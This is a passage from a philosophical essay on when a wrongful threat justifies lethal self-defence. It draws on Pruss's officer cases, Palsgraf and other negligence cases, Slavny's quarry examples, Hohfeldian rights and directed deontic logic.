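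A rescuer who says she is trying to prevent an injustice, rather than to benefit Victim, is harder to answer. Fabre replies that justice also requires the right person to decide whether to enforce it. Parry doubts that preventing injustice, apart from any good it does the victim, is important enough to justify killing. These replies are more convincing for some attackers than for others. Parry finds the requirement to respect Victim's refusal most compelling where the attacker is partly excused, is the victim's own child, or means only to kidnap the victim. If the attacker is a cold-blooded murderer, many people will want the rescuer to shoot. If he is likely to kill again, she can justify shooting him to protect other people, who have not refused defence.

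A refusal also affects only the person who makes it. If five people are in the lift and four refuse help, the passer-by may still shoot to save the fifth.

This makes Consent to Harm look less simple. Bowen accepted Parry's idea in 2021. If Consenter can exclude his own good from Enforcer's reasons for stopping Killer, perhaps he can also exclude it from Killer's reasons for sparing him. Then Killer would do nothing wrong, and the Impermissibility Restriction would imply that he is not liable to any harm. Bowen and Goodrich say that the value of Consenter's life is not Consenter's to control. Someone could accept both positions by holding that Killer is liable to a little harm but that nobody may inflict it if Consenter objects. These claims are compatible because calling Killer liable means only that the harm would not wrong him.

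According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark holds that an attacker is liable because of his victim's rights, so the victim can restore the attacker's own right by refusing protection. If so, the passer-by who shoots despite Victim's refusal threatens to violate the right to life of the man with the saw. Pruss's condition then has the more surprising consequence that he may kill her to save himself, unless, as McMahan would say, his greater wrongdoing forbids it. On Parry's explanation, she acts wrongly, and perhaps wrongs Victim, but she does not wrong the man with the saw. Like the officer, she poses a lethal threat that is wrong for a reason that gives him no right to resist it.

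## Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad: who is wronged, and by which fault

When the officer draws her friend's gun, she wrongs him, and you cannot rely on that wrong to justify shooting her. Courts have long faced a similar question in negligence law, which lets people claim compensation for harm that others carelessly cause. Sometimes a careless act wrongs one person but injures another, who then sues.

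The most famous example is the New York case *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), whose facts Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo set out in his opinion. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform with a ticket to Rockaway Beach. Two men ran to catch a different train that was already moving. One of them jumped aboard with a package and seemed about to fall, so a guard on the train pulled him in while another pushed him from behind. The package fell on the rails. It was wrapped in newspaper, and nobody could have told that it contained fireworks. They exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit Palsgraf. She sued the railroad and won in the lower courts, but the Court of Appeals ruled against her by four votes to three.

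### Cardozo and Andrews

Cardozo was willing to suppose that the guard had wronged the man with the package, but held that Palsgraf had to show "a wrong" to herself. Neither a wrong to somebody else nor antisocial conduct that wronged nobody was enough. The guard had no warning that pushing the man might injure someone so far away, so he was not negligent at all in relation to her.

Cardozo imagines a guard who stumbles over what looks like a bundle of old newspapers but is really a can of dynamite. The guard had every reason to think it was rubbish, so a passenger injured at the far end of the platform has no claim against him. Now suppose the guard stumbles over somebody's valise instead. He may wrong the owner of the valise, but Cardozo saw no reason why that should strengthen the distant passenger's claim. It was similarly hard to believe that your permission to kill the officer could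 depend on a phone call between her and her friend.

Cardozo also noticed that the man and Palsgraf had different kinds of interests at stake. The guards were trying to keep the man safe, so if they wronged him, it was only by endangering his package, whereas Palsgraf was claiming for an injury to her body. Cardozo thought she would have lost even if the interests had been of the same kind. But he left open what should happen when an act wrongs someone by threatening a trivial interest in her property and then unforeseeably injures her body. The version of Pruss's case in which the gun is yours has much the same structure, since the wrong the officer does you concerns the gun, but he threatens your life.

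Judge Andrews, dissenting from Cardozo, argued that everyone owes "the world at large" a duty not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably. Someone who speeds down Broadway wrongs everybody who might have been there, and anyone he in fact injures may sue. Andrews limited liability by requiring the injury to be a *proximate* result of the act, meaning not too remote. He admitted that this limit was not logical and called it "practical politics". In one of his examples, a chauffeur carelessly hits a car that, unknown to him, is full of dynamite. The explosion kills a man on the pavement and startles a nursemaid ten blocks away, who drops a baby. Andrews thought the chauffeur had unreasonably endangered both the man and the baby, so if the baby cannot recover damages, it is only because its injury is too remote. Palsgraf was apparently no more than thirty feet from the explosion, and he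 would have let her keep her award.

Andrews thought the guard had breached a duty to Palsgraf herself, because the guard owed it to everyone. He did not think she could rely on the other passenger's claim. The judges therefore agreed that she needed a claim of her own, but disagreed about how many people a careless act wrongs. Even Andrews's wide duty would not help you against the officer. It forbids unreasonable threats to people's safety, and it is reasonable for her to threaten yours while you are trying to kill her.

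### Hector and Bertha

Cardozo limited the duty of care to people whom the agent could foresee endangering. Read literally, this limit would excuse a man who carelessly blows up a building and injures someone he had every reason to think was elsewhere. Jed Lewinsohn's *I Didn't Know It Was You* attributes a better rule to Cardozo, called Danger Zone. Suppose an agent should realise that an act creates an unreasonable risk of harming someone or other with a certain property, such as being in a particular place or drinking from a particular water source. The agent then owes everyone who turns out to have that property, and nobody else, a duty not to perform the act. The agent must be able to foresee that whoever is in the zone may get hurt, but need not be able to foresee who will be there.

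In Lewinsohn's example, someone does something today that will endanger anyone in a certain building at noon tomorrow. He has decisive reason to believe that Hector will be in the building and that Bertha will be across town. In fact Bertha is in the building and Hector is across town. On this rule, the agent wrongs Bertha but not Hector. If Bertha is hurt, the agent cannot answer her complaint by saying "I couldn't have known that you'd be there." If the explosion unforeseeably reaches Hector, he is in Palsgraf's position, even though the agent expected him to be inside.

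Lewinsohn thinks these verdicts are right morally as well as legally, but that the usual theories cannot explain them. On Joseph Raz's theory, a person has a right when one of their interests is a sufficient reason to place another person under a duty. Lewinsohn replies with a case in which a man sets off an explosion in a field to save his job, knowing that it will injure some unidentified person there. It injures Mutz, who was very unlikely to be in the field. The explosion is far more powerful than anyone could have foreseen, so it also injures Lutz, who was just as unlikely to be in the field and is across town. The man seems to wrong Mutz but not Lutz, yet his act has the same actual and expected effects on both men's interests. People have an interest in not getting hurt, but not a separate interest in not getting hurt inside a danger zone. So if the man's duty rests on Mutz's interests,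 it should rest on Lutz's too.

A person's attitudes do not determine whom he wrongs either. Suppose the man who endangers the building is devoted to Bertha and does it for her sake. He does not lack concern for her, but he still wrongs her if she turns out to be inside. Or suppose a burglar chooses one house in a row of identical houses because its lights are off. He disregards the neighbours' property rights as much as the owner's, but he wrongs only the owner he robs.

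Saying that the victims are the people whose rights the act violates doesn't help explain who is wronged. If having a right consists in having a victim's powers, such as the power to demand compensation, then the right cannot explain why someone has those powers. If a right is more basic than those powers, we still need to know why Mutz has one and Lutz doesn't.

Lewinsohn himself thinks that social practice determines who counts as a victim. Many people who reject retribution think that we may punish someone only under a general practice that is fair and does some good. Lewinsohn thinks that angry blame needs the same kind of justification because it also makes people suffer. He adds that practices vary. Maimonides taught that a victim who keeps refusing to forgive after repeated apologies becomes the offender, whereas many secular people think that the victim of a serious wrong may refuse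 forever.

This example shows that communities differ about how long a victim keeps a victim's powers, but not about who the victim is. Lewinsohn also says he has only indicated how a full argument for his view would go. Even if he is right, his view is hard to extend to self-defence. If Bertha sees the man about to set off his explosion and can stop him only by shooting him, surely she may shoot, whatever her community's customs about apology and compensation.

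Lewinsohn can accept this, because he is explaining who may resent a wrong and demand repair, not what makes an act impermissible. He also concedes that his argument about Mutz and Lutz does not refute a theory like Thomson's, on which harming someone without justification infringes their right even if the agent is blameless. He objects that such a theory gives rights to people who have no grounds for resentment. That is no drawback in a theory of self-defence, because even if you may kill the falling man, you have no reason to resent him.

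### Three explosions in a quarry

Adam Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, agrees with Lewinsohn about who the victims are, but denies that this is a matter of convention. He argues against the principle, inspired by Cardozo, that one person wrongs another only if he is at fault *in relation to* that person. Slavny applies the principle only to wrongs that require fault, such as negligently injuring someone, since breaking a promise may wrong the person it was made to even if the promisor is not at fault.

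In each of his three main cases, Ali sets up an explosion in a quarry and does not put up a fence:

1. Hikers often pass through, and the explosion injures a hiker named Bea.
2. Nobody ever passes through. An unforeseeable storm catches Cat, who is paragliding miles away, and blows Cat into the quarry, where the explosion injures Cat.
3. Hikers often pass through, and Ali puts Bea's life at risk, but she escapes injury. The storm blows Cat into the quarry, and the explosion injures Cat.

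Ali wrongs Bea in the first case. He does not wrong Cat in the second, because he had no reason to think that anyone would be near the explosion. The third case is a puzzle because Ali still could not have foreseen Cat's arrival, but he should have put up a fence for the hikers, and if he had, he would not have injured Cat. Slavny thinks that Ali wrongs Cat, although he is at fault only in relation to the hikers.

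Slavny answers the objection that Ali's relation to Cat is the same in the second and third cases. In the third, he argues, Ali harms Cat *through a negligent act*, and this is itself a relation between them. He adds that he would rather have someone break his arm in an honest accident than in a botched attempt to kill the person beside him.

Slavny's main argument is about guilt. Bernard Williams used the term *agent-regret* for what people feel about harm they have caused, whether or not they were at fault. In the second case, Ali should feel agent-regret, and his friends may comfort him by saying that it wasn't his fault, which they could not say in the third case. One could reply that in the third case Ali should feel guilty only towards the hikers, whom he put at risk. Slavny finds it odd to suppose that Ali could face Cat, whose injuries are life-changing, and feel no guilt towards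 Cat. He also imagines that Ali has innocently injured another person, Delta, and can apologise to only one of them, and he thinks Ali should apologise to Cat.

This is good evidence that Ali's carelessness affects what he owes Cat. It is less clear that he has wronged Cat, because his carelessness might make him more responsible for the injury without making the injury a wrong.

Slavny's first proposal is that we wrong anyone we harm through a wrongful act, even if the act was wrong because of a fault towards somebody else or towards nobody in particular. He adds that the harm must not come about in too freakish a way. In a fourth case, the explosion collapses a cave half a mile away, which starts a landslide another half mile off that injures Cat. It is less intuitive that Ali wrongs Cat here, and his causal condition may explain why.

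But the proposal still covers cases in which the harm has nothing to do with why the act is wrong. Suppose Ali defrauds Bea, believing that she has no family, and leaves her destitute. Bea does have a relative, Cat, who is traumatised by her ruin. Or suppose Ali blows up a priceless artefact for fun, having fenced off the site, and harms Cat, who has wandered in through a gap made by animals. Slavny is prepared to say that Ali wrongs Cat even in these cases, because guilt still seems more fitting than mere regret. For readers who disagree, he offers a narrower proposal.

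### Sheep without pens

English judges dealt with this kind of mismatch more than fifty years before Palsgraf sued. According to LawTeacher's *Gorris v Scott* (2019), a shipowner contracted to bring sheep to England from a foreign port. An order under an Act of 1869 on contagious animal diseases required ships to divide such sheep into pens of a fixed size. The shipowner allegedly ignored the order, and the sea washed some of the sheep overboard. Their owner sued over the missing pens and lost. Chief Baron Kelly explained in his 1874 judgment that Parliament had passed the Act "merely for sanitary purposes", to stop infected animals from infecting others, as quoted by ICLR, the publisher of England's official law reports.

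According to a teaching note from Rutgers, the missing pens did cause the loss, in the sense that the sheep would not otherwise have gone overboard. So the sheep's owner lost for a different reason from Palsgraf. Nobody doubted that the shipowner had dealings with him, but the order did not protect him against that kind of loss. When someone sues over the breach of a statute, American courts generally check both that the statute protects people like the claimant and that it protects them against the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

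Judges apply similar reasoning to careless advice. In a 2017 judgment of the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sumption used Lord Hoffmann's example of a mountaineer who asks a doctor whether his knee is fit for a difficult climb. The doctor carelessly says yes. The mountaineer goes, which he would not have done if he had known the truth, and is hurt in an accident that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor has wronged the mountaineer himself, but she is not liable for the injury, because it was not her job to protect him from the ordinary dangers of mountains.

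In 2021, the UK Supreme Court applied the principle to a real doctor in *Khan v Meadows*. Ms Meadows had consulted Dr Khan to find out whether she carried the haemophilia gene, and later had a son with both haemophilia and autism. The court held Dr Khan liable for the costs of the son's haemophilia but not for those of his autism.

Slavny's second proposal adds a condition much like the one in these cases. We wrong the people we harm through a wrongful act only if what happens to them is *sufficiently similar* to what made the act wrong. Ali should have put up the fence because an explosion might injure hikers, and an explosion injured Cat, so he wrongs Cat in the third quarry case. He does not wrong Cat by defrauding Bea or by blowing up the artefact. The landslide does not meet the condition either, because the danger from explosives made Ali's act wrong.

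It is hard to say how similar the harms must be. Being the same type of harm cannot be enough, since explosions and landslides both cause bodily injury. Nor can we require that the agent could foresee exactly how the harm came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left some equipment unattended. A boy playing with it tripped over a lamp, which fell into a hole and exploded, burning him. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns were foreseeable, even if the explosion wasn't. Slavny accepts that there will be borderline cases, but notes that we already draw a similar line when deciding what counts as murder. If Ali shoots at Bea and the bullet bounces off a wall and kills her, he has murdered her. If he misses, and she jumps away in fright and is killed by lightning where she lands, he hasn't murdered her, even if the lightning was no less likely than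 the ricochet.

Another objection is that both proposals give claims to too many people, most of whom the agent could never have in mind. Slavny answers with the example of a button that will kill a random person somewhere in the world. Everyone has a right that Ali not press it, but his duty is no more burdensome than if only one person had that right, since he only has to leave the button alone. Similarly, Ali can respect Cat's rights simply by respecting Bea's. Slavny also considers the objection that his view counts a single fault twice, once against Bea and once against Cat. He thinks this would matter if we were punishing Ali, but not if Ali owes apologies or compensation. If the explosion had injured twenty hikers, each would have a claim, although Ali's carelessness would be no worse.

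### The officer's shot

Slavny does not discuss self-defence, but we can apply his proposals to Pruss's officer. Suppose that while you are trying to kill her, she shoots you with the gun she promised her friend not to use. Her act is wrong because it breaks her promise, and it harms you. On Slavny's first proposal, she seems to wrong you, even though you would have no complaint if she had used her own gun.

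A defender of the proposal could say that the broken promise did not cause your injury, because the officer would otherwise have shot you with her own gun. But suppose her own gun shoots slightly low, which she has no way of knowing, so that a shot from it would have stopped you without killing you. You would then have lived if she had kept her promise, just as the sheep would have stayed on board if the shipowner had installed the pens. It is still hard to believe that she wrongs you by killing you. On her evidence, the two guns were equally dangerous to you, and the promise was not made to protect you from either.

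In answer to the worry about too many claims, Slavny holds that wronging someone in Cat's position also violates a right. If so, the first proposal gives you a right against the officer. But if she respected her friend's right by putting his gun away and then shot you with her own, she would respect your right too. A right that she can respect while killing you is not a right to life. At most, it is a right that she not kill you *wrongfully*, whatever makes the killing wrong.

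The first proposal is more plausible if we limit it to people who are not liable to the harm they suffer. All of Slavny's victims are innocent, so he loses nothing by accepting the limit. But then the officer does not wrong you, because you have lost your right not to be killed. That loss was already the best explanation of why you may not shoot her.

The second proposal need not imply that she wrongs you. Her act is wrong because her friend was entitled to decide whether she used his gun, and a bullet wound is nothing like losing control of one's property. But what the proposal implies may depend on why the friend made her promise. Suppose he did so because he could not bear the thought of his gun killing anyone. Your death is then exactly what he wanted to prevent, and it seems similar enough to what makes her act wrong. You still may not kill her to save yourself, and a passer-by may not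 kill her to save you. The friend's reason may make his complaint more serious, but it does not give you one.

Pruss's requirement that a threat must wrong a person *in a particular way* therefore concerns why the threat is wrong, as well as what would happen to the person. If she shoots you, you die whether she violates your right to life or merely breaks her word about a gun. As with the engineer who swore an oath, the threat has to be wrong because it infringes the right to life. It is not enough for the act to be wrong for a reason that has something to do with death, as when the friend cannot bear the thought of a killing.

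Slavny's similarity condition is more useful for McMahan's question about what a person must be culpable *for* to become liable. Suppose that in the third quarry case, Cat is lying in the quarry and can stop Ali from setting off the explosion only by shooting him. Ali is at fault for exposing hikers to an explosion, and an explosion is what threatens Cat. In McMahan's example, the driver's lie to his wife has no such connection to the danger of being run over. So even someone who thinks that liability requires fault can hold that Cat may shoot, although Ali was not at fault in relation to Cat.

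## Acting wrongly, wronging a person, and violating a particular right

We can describe what is wrong with a threat in more or less detail. Let *a* and *b* be people, *x* something that *a* does, and *r* a right that *b* holds against *a*. Then each of these statements adds a detail to the one above it:

1. *a* acts wrongly in doing *x*.
2. *a* wrongs *b* in doing *x*.
3. *a* wrongs *b* in doing *x* by violating right *r*.

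Wronging *b* still means breaching a duty owed to *b*. *a* violates *r* only if infringing *r* would make the act wrong even without any unrelated fault, such as a broken oath.

A person can act wrongly without wronging anyone, perhaps by cutting down an ancient tree. On the usual view, she can also wrong someone without acting wrongly, as the engineer does when she justifiably turns the trolley towards the workman. But anyone who violates a person's right both acts wrongly and wrongs that person.

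The person wronged need not be the one who loses most. Roth (2020), in *Directed Duty, Practical Intimacy, and Legal Wronging*, imagines promising a man that he will visit the man's elderly parents, who don't know he is coming. If Roth stays at home, it is the son he wrongs, even though the parents lose a visit and the son is only mildly annoyed.

The earlier cases compare as follows, assuming that nothing less than killing would stop the threat:

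| Threat | Does the threatener act wrongly? | Does she or he wrong the person threatened? | Which of that person's rights does the threat violate? | Does it justify killing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A murderer attacks his victim | Yes | Yes | Life | Yes |
| A kidnapper means to lock a woman up for three years | Yes | Yes | Freedom | Yes, according to Steinhoff |
| The officer aims her own gun while you attack her | No | No | None | No |
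| The officer aims her own gun after you surrender | Yes | Yes | Life | Yes |
| The officer aims her friend's gun while you attack her | Yes | No | None | No |
| The same, but the gun is yours | Yes | Yes | Your claim about the gun | No |
| The engineer turns the trolley to save five | No | Yes | None, though she infringes the right to life | Disputed |
| The same, but she pulls the lever she swore not to touch | Yes | Yes | None, though she infringes the right to life | No more than if she had sworn nothing |
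| Killer ends Consenter's life with his consent | Yes | No | None | No |

### Why the first two statements are not enough

Pruss rejected three conditions one at a time. The table supports a more general argument, which covers every rule that depends only on whether a threat is wrong and whether it wrongs the person threatened:

1. Such a rule gives the same verdict on any two threats that are alike in both respects.
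2. The murderer acts wrongly and wrongs his victim. The officer who draws a gun she promised you not to use also acts wrongly and wrongs you.
3. So the rule gives the same verdict on both threats.
4. But the victim may kill the murderer, and you may not kill the officer.
5. So the rule is mistaken about at least one of them.

It doesn't matter how complicated the rule is or how it combines the two facts. Requiring the threat to be lethal, voluntary and culpable does not help, because both threats are all three.

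The argument depends on your still having a claim about your gun while you attack the officer, which Steinhoff's view of attackers puts in some doubt. The pair of cases about the engineer with two levers avoids this weakness, because the workman has attacked nobody and so has all his rights. The engineer acts wrongly by pulling the lever she swore not to touch, and she wrongs the workman by killing him, but her oath does not make it permissible for him to kill her. This pair will persuade only people who think that he may not kill an engineer who has sworn nothing.

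The murderer's victim and the officer's attacker may also differ in too many other ways. For a closer comparison, suppose the gun is yours and the officer aims it at you while you are attacking her. You surrender, and she keeps aiming. She breaks the same promise to you before and after you surrender, and she acts wrongly and wrongs you throughout, but you may kill her only after you surrender.

A rule could avoid the argument by considering *how gravely* the threat wrongs the person threatened. The godmother who draws the gun your son used to kill himself wrongs you gravely, but perhaps less gravely than a murderer would. If so, a rule that sets the threshold between them fits the cases. But we would still need to explain why murder is the graver wrong, and the obvious explanation is that a murderer violates his victim's right to life. So we would need to know which right a threat violates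 before we could apply the rule.

### Do the plain facts settle it?

Another reply is that we don't need any of this moral vocabulary. You are attacking the officer, whereas the murderer's victim isn't attacking anyone. Perhaps you may kill someone who threatens your life unless you are threatening theirs.

This reply is right that the cases always differ in some non-moral fact. Hardly anyone thinks that killing could be permissible in only one of two cases that are alike in every non-moral respect. So the argument from the table shows only that knowing whether the threat is wrong and whom it wrongs is not enough to settle whether killing is permissible. It does not show that the non-moral facts as a whole leave that question open.

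But it is hard to state the rule in terms of plain facts. As it stands, the victim in Murder would lose his permission as soon as he picked up the grenade, because he would then be threatening his attacker. The rule also fails if only the person who threatens first loses permission. When an officer aims at a man who is about to shoot a hostage, she is the first of the two to threaten the other, and he still may not shoot her. If we also count threats to third parties, we need an exception for attackers who have surrendered and another for people like Consenter, who have threatened nobody but have agreed to die.

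We decide whether to add each exception by asking whether the threat would violate somebody's right. A complete list might lead us to the correct verdict every time, but without the idea of a right we could not explain why the list contained those facts and not others.

### Hohfeld's salad and Thompson's lie

Much of this vocabulary comes from Hohfeld, who insisted that privileges, like claims, hold between particular people. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, quotes his example of a man, X, who owns a salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X then has no privilege of eating the salad as regards Y, but he still has that privilege as regards A, B, C and D, with whom he has made no such contract. Eating it would therefore wrong Y but not A.

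The officer is in X's position. She has no privilege with respect to her friend to use his gun, but she has one with respect to you while you are attacking her. If the gun is yours, the difference no longer depends on whom she owes the duty to, so we have to look at what the duty requires. She owes you a duty not to use your gun, but she doesn't owe you a duty not to shoot you.

Hohfeld wrote only about relations between people and had no separate notion of simply acting wrongly. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, Michael Thompson (not Judith Thomson, who devised the truck driver example) distinguishes acting wrongly from wronging someone. He calls judgements such as "X did wrong in doing A" *monadic*, because they concern one agent, and judgements such as "X wronged Y by doing A" *bipolar*, because they link two. He finds the same contrast in law, where a lawsuit over a contract sets one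 party against another, but a verdict of "guilty" describes only the defendant. Even if the crime has a victim, he adds, a rare bird or an old building could have been in the victim's place.

Thompson thinks that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone. Suppose you pry unjustly into his affairs and he lies to you. The lie does not seem to wrong you, but he would still be ashamed of it. You are "the occasion, not the victim" of his wrongdoing. When the officer breaks her oath to stop your attack, you seem to be in the same position.

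Markovich would instead say that everyone has a claim against everyone else that they not commit crimes, which explains why American courts announce prosecutions in the name of the People. If breaking a public oath is similar, the officer wrongs you after all, along with the rest of the community. But you still may not kill the officer. So even a theory on which every wrong act wrongs somebody has to distinguish between the rights that such acts violate.

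Thompson's "X wronged Y by doing A" specifies what X did but not which right X violated. For example, "The officer wronged you by drawing your gun" doesn't specify whether she violated your claim about the gun or your right to life.

### Two acts, or the wrong choice of gun

One could defend the simple rule, that a wrongful lethal threat justifies killing, by denying that the officer's threat is wrongful. Perhaps she performs two acts at once, a permissible threat against you and an impermissible use of her friend's gun.

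But acts are hard to count. If we count bodily movements, the officer performs one act, and it is wrong. If we count more finely, she threatens you, uses the gun, breaks her promise and *threatens you with her friend's gun*. This last act is both a lethal threat and wrong, so we need a reason to ignore it. The natural reason is that it is wrong only because of the promise, not because of what it threatens to do to you. But this relies on the distinction that the two-act description was meant to replace.

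Only her choice of gun is wrong, which suggests a better proposal. Perhaps a lethal threat justifies killing only if it is wrong *compared with making no threat at all*. This rule fits all of Pruss's versions.

To test it, we need a version in which the friend's gun is the officer's only weapon. That would normally cancel the promise. So suppose, in a case that is not Pruss's, that she has left her own gun at the station, but her partner is beside her with a gun trained on you and will shoot you if you don't stop. Her life doesn't depend on breaking the promise, so it still binds her. She draws her friend's gun anyway, because she wants to know how it feels.

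The rule wrongly permits you to kill her, because she should have made no threat at all. You may not kill her, since you are still attacking her and would have faced her partner's gun instead if she had kept her promise.

A small change to the case also answers the two-act reply. Suppose the gun is the officer's own, and she has promised her husband to leave any shooting to her partner whenever that is safe. The threat itself then breaks her promise, so we cannot call it permissible and say that the wrong lies in something else she does at the same time. The threat is wrong, yet you still may not kill her for it. This case is also more convincing than the nun's vow, because the officer can keep her promise at no risk to anyone but you.

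### What rights theorists already had

Perhaps none of this is new. Philosophers who explain self-defence by appeal to rights have usually named the right that matters, as Thomson did with the right not to be killed.

Much of this is true, and Pruss's argument is mainly a problem for people who hope to explain self-defence by the wrongness of threats. But the example of the engineer with two levers shows that we need to know not only which right an act infringes, but also whether the act is wrong because it infringes that right.

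Philosophers also dispute whether every wronging violates a right. In *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity* (2017), Julian Jonker discusses Cornell's and Frick's counterexamples to a suggestion he attributes to Bentham, that claim-rights and wrongings always correspond. If a person can wrong someone without violating any of his rights, the fact that she wrongs him is an even poorer guide to whether he may kill her.

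Jonker defends the correspondence by arguing that rights can be more or less abstract, for example general rather than specific, or indefinite rather than definite. A wronging that seems to match no right may then match an abstract one. But if people had a single very general right not to be wronged, the murderer and the officer would violate the same right. The condition for lethal defence therefore requires rights specific enough to distinguish a claim about a gun from a claim about a life.

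In a draft of *Two Concepts of Directed Obligation* (2024), Brendan de Kenessey (2019) argues instead that owing something to a person does not reduce to rights and moral obligation. He claims that I can be obligated *to you* to do something without being morally obligated to do it. The engineer may be an example, since she owes it to the workman not to kill him although morality permits her to turn the trolley. If de Kenessey is right, a theory that includes rights and wrong acts must still add the idea of an obligation to someone.

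### An obligation with no one on the other end

Logicians have met a similar problem when formalising reasoning about duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the most widely studied system, standard deontic logic. This system has one basic operator, OB, meaning "it is obligatory that", which applies to a single sentence. If *p* is "the door is shut", then OB *p* is "it is obligatory that the door is shut". An act is impermissible when it is obligatory that it not happen.

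Logicians usually explain the operator using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Some of these worlds are acceptable relative to ours, meaning that everything obligatory in our world happens in them. OB *p* is true if *p* is true in every acceptable world.

In this system, a wrong act is one that happens in no acceptable world. Both the murderer's killing and the officer's drawing of her friend's gun fit this definition, but the system cannot express that the first wrongs the person threatened and the second wrongs someone else. Naming more people in the sentence does not help, because "It is obligatory that Roth visits the parents" mentions the parents, but Roth owes the visit to their son.

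Logicians can add the agent with a second operator, "Jane brings it about that". This lets them distinguish two easily confused duties. If it is obligatory that Jane *not bring it about* that a candle is lit, she must not light it. If it is obligatory that she *bring it about* that it is not lit, she must also stop other people from lighting it, perhaps by locking it in a box. With this operator, logicians can express who has the duty, but still not to whom she owes it.

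According to Markovich, the logicians Herrestad and Krogh called this problem a "loss of direction". They solved it by attaching two people to the operator. We can write O(a→b) *p* for "*a* owes it to *b* that *p*". On her version, each ordered pair of people has its own set of acceptable worlds. A world in which the officer draws her friend's gun can therefore be unacceptable as regards the friend and acceptable as regards you:

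- O(officer→friend) *she does not use his gun*: true.
- O(officer→you) *she does not use his gun*: false, while you are attacking her.
- O(murderer→victim) *he does not kill the victim*: true.

Thompson proposes a similar notation. He notes that if we fix the person to whom the duty is owed, say Sylvia, we get an ordinary operator, "is required, as far as Sylvia is concerned, to". Each person then has, in effect, a separate set of rules for how everyone else must treat them. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) still uses this approach, treating a claim-right as an obligation directed to its holder and a privilege as a directed permission.

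When the gun is yours, both the officer and the murderer breach a duty to the person they threaten. The formulas now differ only in what follows the operator, since she owes it to you not to use your gun and he owes it to his victim not to kill him. Possible-worlds semantics does not always distinguish such duties. Suppose your gun is the officer's only weapon and her partner is ready to shoot. In every world still open to her where she kills you, she uses your gun. She does not use it in any world that is acceptable as regards you, so she does not kill you in any of those worlds. The logic then implies that she owes it to you not to kill you, which is the same duty the murderer owes his victim.

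We can avoid this by considering more worlds, including some in which she brought her own gun from the station. In some of those she kills you with it and breaches no duty to you, so the unwanted duty disappears.

But extra worlds don't help if the promise is itself about killing you. Suppose the officer once promised you that if you ever attacked her, she would leave any shooting to her partner. Her promise gives her a duty to you not to kill you, and your right to life, if you still had it, would give her a duty to you with the same content.

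Now you attack her, and she takes aim although her partner is ready. You can complain that she gave you her word, but it seems that you may not kill her. This verdict is less secure than the one about the gun, because the promise does concern who may take your life. If it is correct, then to tell whether you may kill her, we need to know what she owes, that she owes it to you, and why she owes it to you.

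### Adding the reason

Several logicians have tried to represent the reasons behind obligations. They often start from the idea that obligation is *hyperintensional*, meaning that replacing the sentence after "it is obligatory that" with another that is true in exactly the same worlds can change whether the whole statement is true. *A Hyperintensional Logical Framework for Deontic Reasons* (2017), co-written by Federico Faroldi, makes the same claim about normative reasons and proposes a logic for them.

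One way to draw finer distinctions is *truthmaker semantics*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kit Fine. It interprets a sentence by the states that make it true, with nothing irrelevant added, instead of by the worlds in which it is true. For example, "It is raining" is true in the same worlds as "either it is raining and the sun is shining, or it is raining and the sun is not shining". Whether the sun is shining is part of what makes the longer sentence true, but it is irrelevant to the shorter one.

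We can treat the officer's promise in the same way. "She does not use your gun" is true in the same worlds as "either she does not use your gun and you live, or she does not use your gun and you die", but only the longer sentence is partly about your life. The promise was about the gun, so a logic in which the two sentences are interchangeable loses something that matters to whether you may kill her.

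Truthmakers do not solve the problem of your old friend's promise, because the promise and the right to life require the same thing. To solve it, the logic has to mention reasons directly. In *A Truthmaker Semantics for Reason-Based Conditionals*, Giordani and Saitta identify reasons with facts that trigger norms. Their paper is not about self-defence, but on an approach like theirs, the fact that your friend promised and the fact that you are not attacking anyone could separately trigger the same duty.

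It is not settled whether obligation is hyperintensional. Svoboda quotes Glavaničová's remark that the main motivation for treating it that way has come from the paradoxes of deontic logic. In the best known, Ross's paradox, standard deontic logic lets us infer from "it is obligatory that the letter is mailed" that it is obligatory that the letter is mailed or burned. Some logicians defend the inference, arguing that the conclusion is true but misleading to say.

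A simpler remedy is to add a third label to the operator, for the right or promise the duty rests on. Thompson already thinks directed operators need an index for the system of rules, since you may owe Sylvia one thing under US law and another under Pennsylvania law. A label for the right would let us state Pruss's condition. It would not explain how a promise differs from a right to life, but that explanation is not needed in the logic.

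### Apology, compensation and forgiveness

Even a strict pacifist needs these distinctions to decide what people owe one another after a wrong.

Markovich defines a legal duty partly by the consequences of breaching it. On her definition, one person owes it to another to do something if and only if, necessarily, failing to do it gives the other a claim against the courts that they make the first person compensate for the failure. Jonker's *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* similarly ties moral duties to apology and forgiveness. Jonker does not think that a special right to *demand* what one is owed could show whom a duty is owed to, because anyone may insist that a person keep a promise. It is sometimes good that others do so, for example when the person promised is too timid to speak up.

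Suppose the officer shoots you with your own gun while you are attacking her, and you survive. She may owe you an apology for using the gun, and the cost of repairing it if she scratched it, but nothing for the wound. If a murderer had shot you with the same gun, he would also owe you an apology and compensation for the wound. You can forgive the murderer for taking the gun without forgiving him for shooting you, but you have nothing to forgive the officer for except using the gun. Both act wrongly and wrong you, so those two facts cannot determine what either owes you.

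*Defensive and Remedial Liability*, by Sandy Steel, gives a reason to expect defence and compensation to depend on the same distinctions. Steel claims that the facts that make a person liable to defensive force are the same as, or very similar to, those that make a person liable to bear the cost of compensation. Suppose someone is about to inject you with a poison that has a 75 per cent chance of killing you, and you can stop him only by breaking his arm. Now suppose he has already injected you, and you can reach the antidote only by breaking his arm. It is hard to see why the reasons that permit you to break his arm should differ much between the two cases.

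The same is true of lesser rights. If someone is about to take your bag, you may grab his arm, and if he is already running away with it, Steel thinks you may trip him into a hedge. The officer's friend may likewise use a little force to get his gun back, but he may not kill her for it.

Compensation is not always a sign that the payer has wronged the recipient. In one of Steel's examples, a stranger who has no duty to help lets you break his arm so that you can avoid serious harm. You do not wrong him, but gratitude may require you to offer him compensation. Steel points out that forcing you to pay would not express gratitude, so the stranger may not exact the money, whereas the murderer's victim may. An enforceable debt is therefore better evidence of a wrong, and its amount depends on which right the wrongdoer violated.

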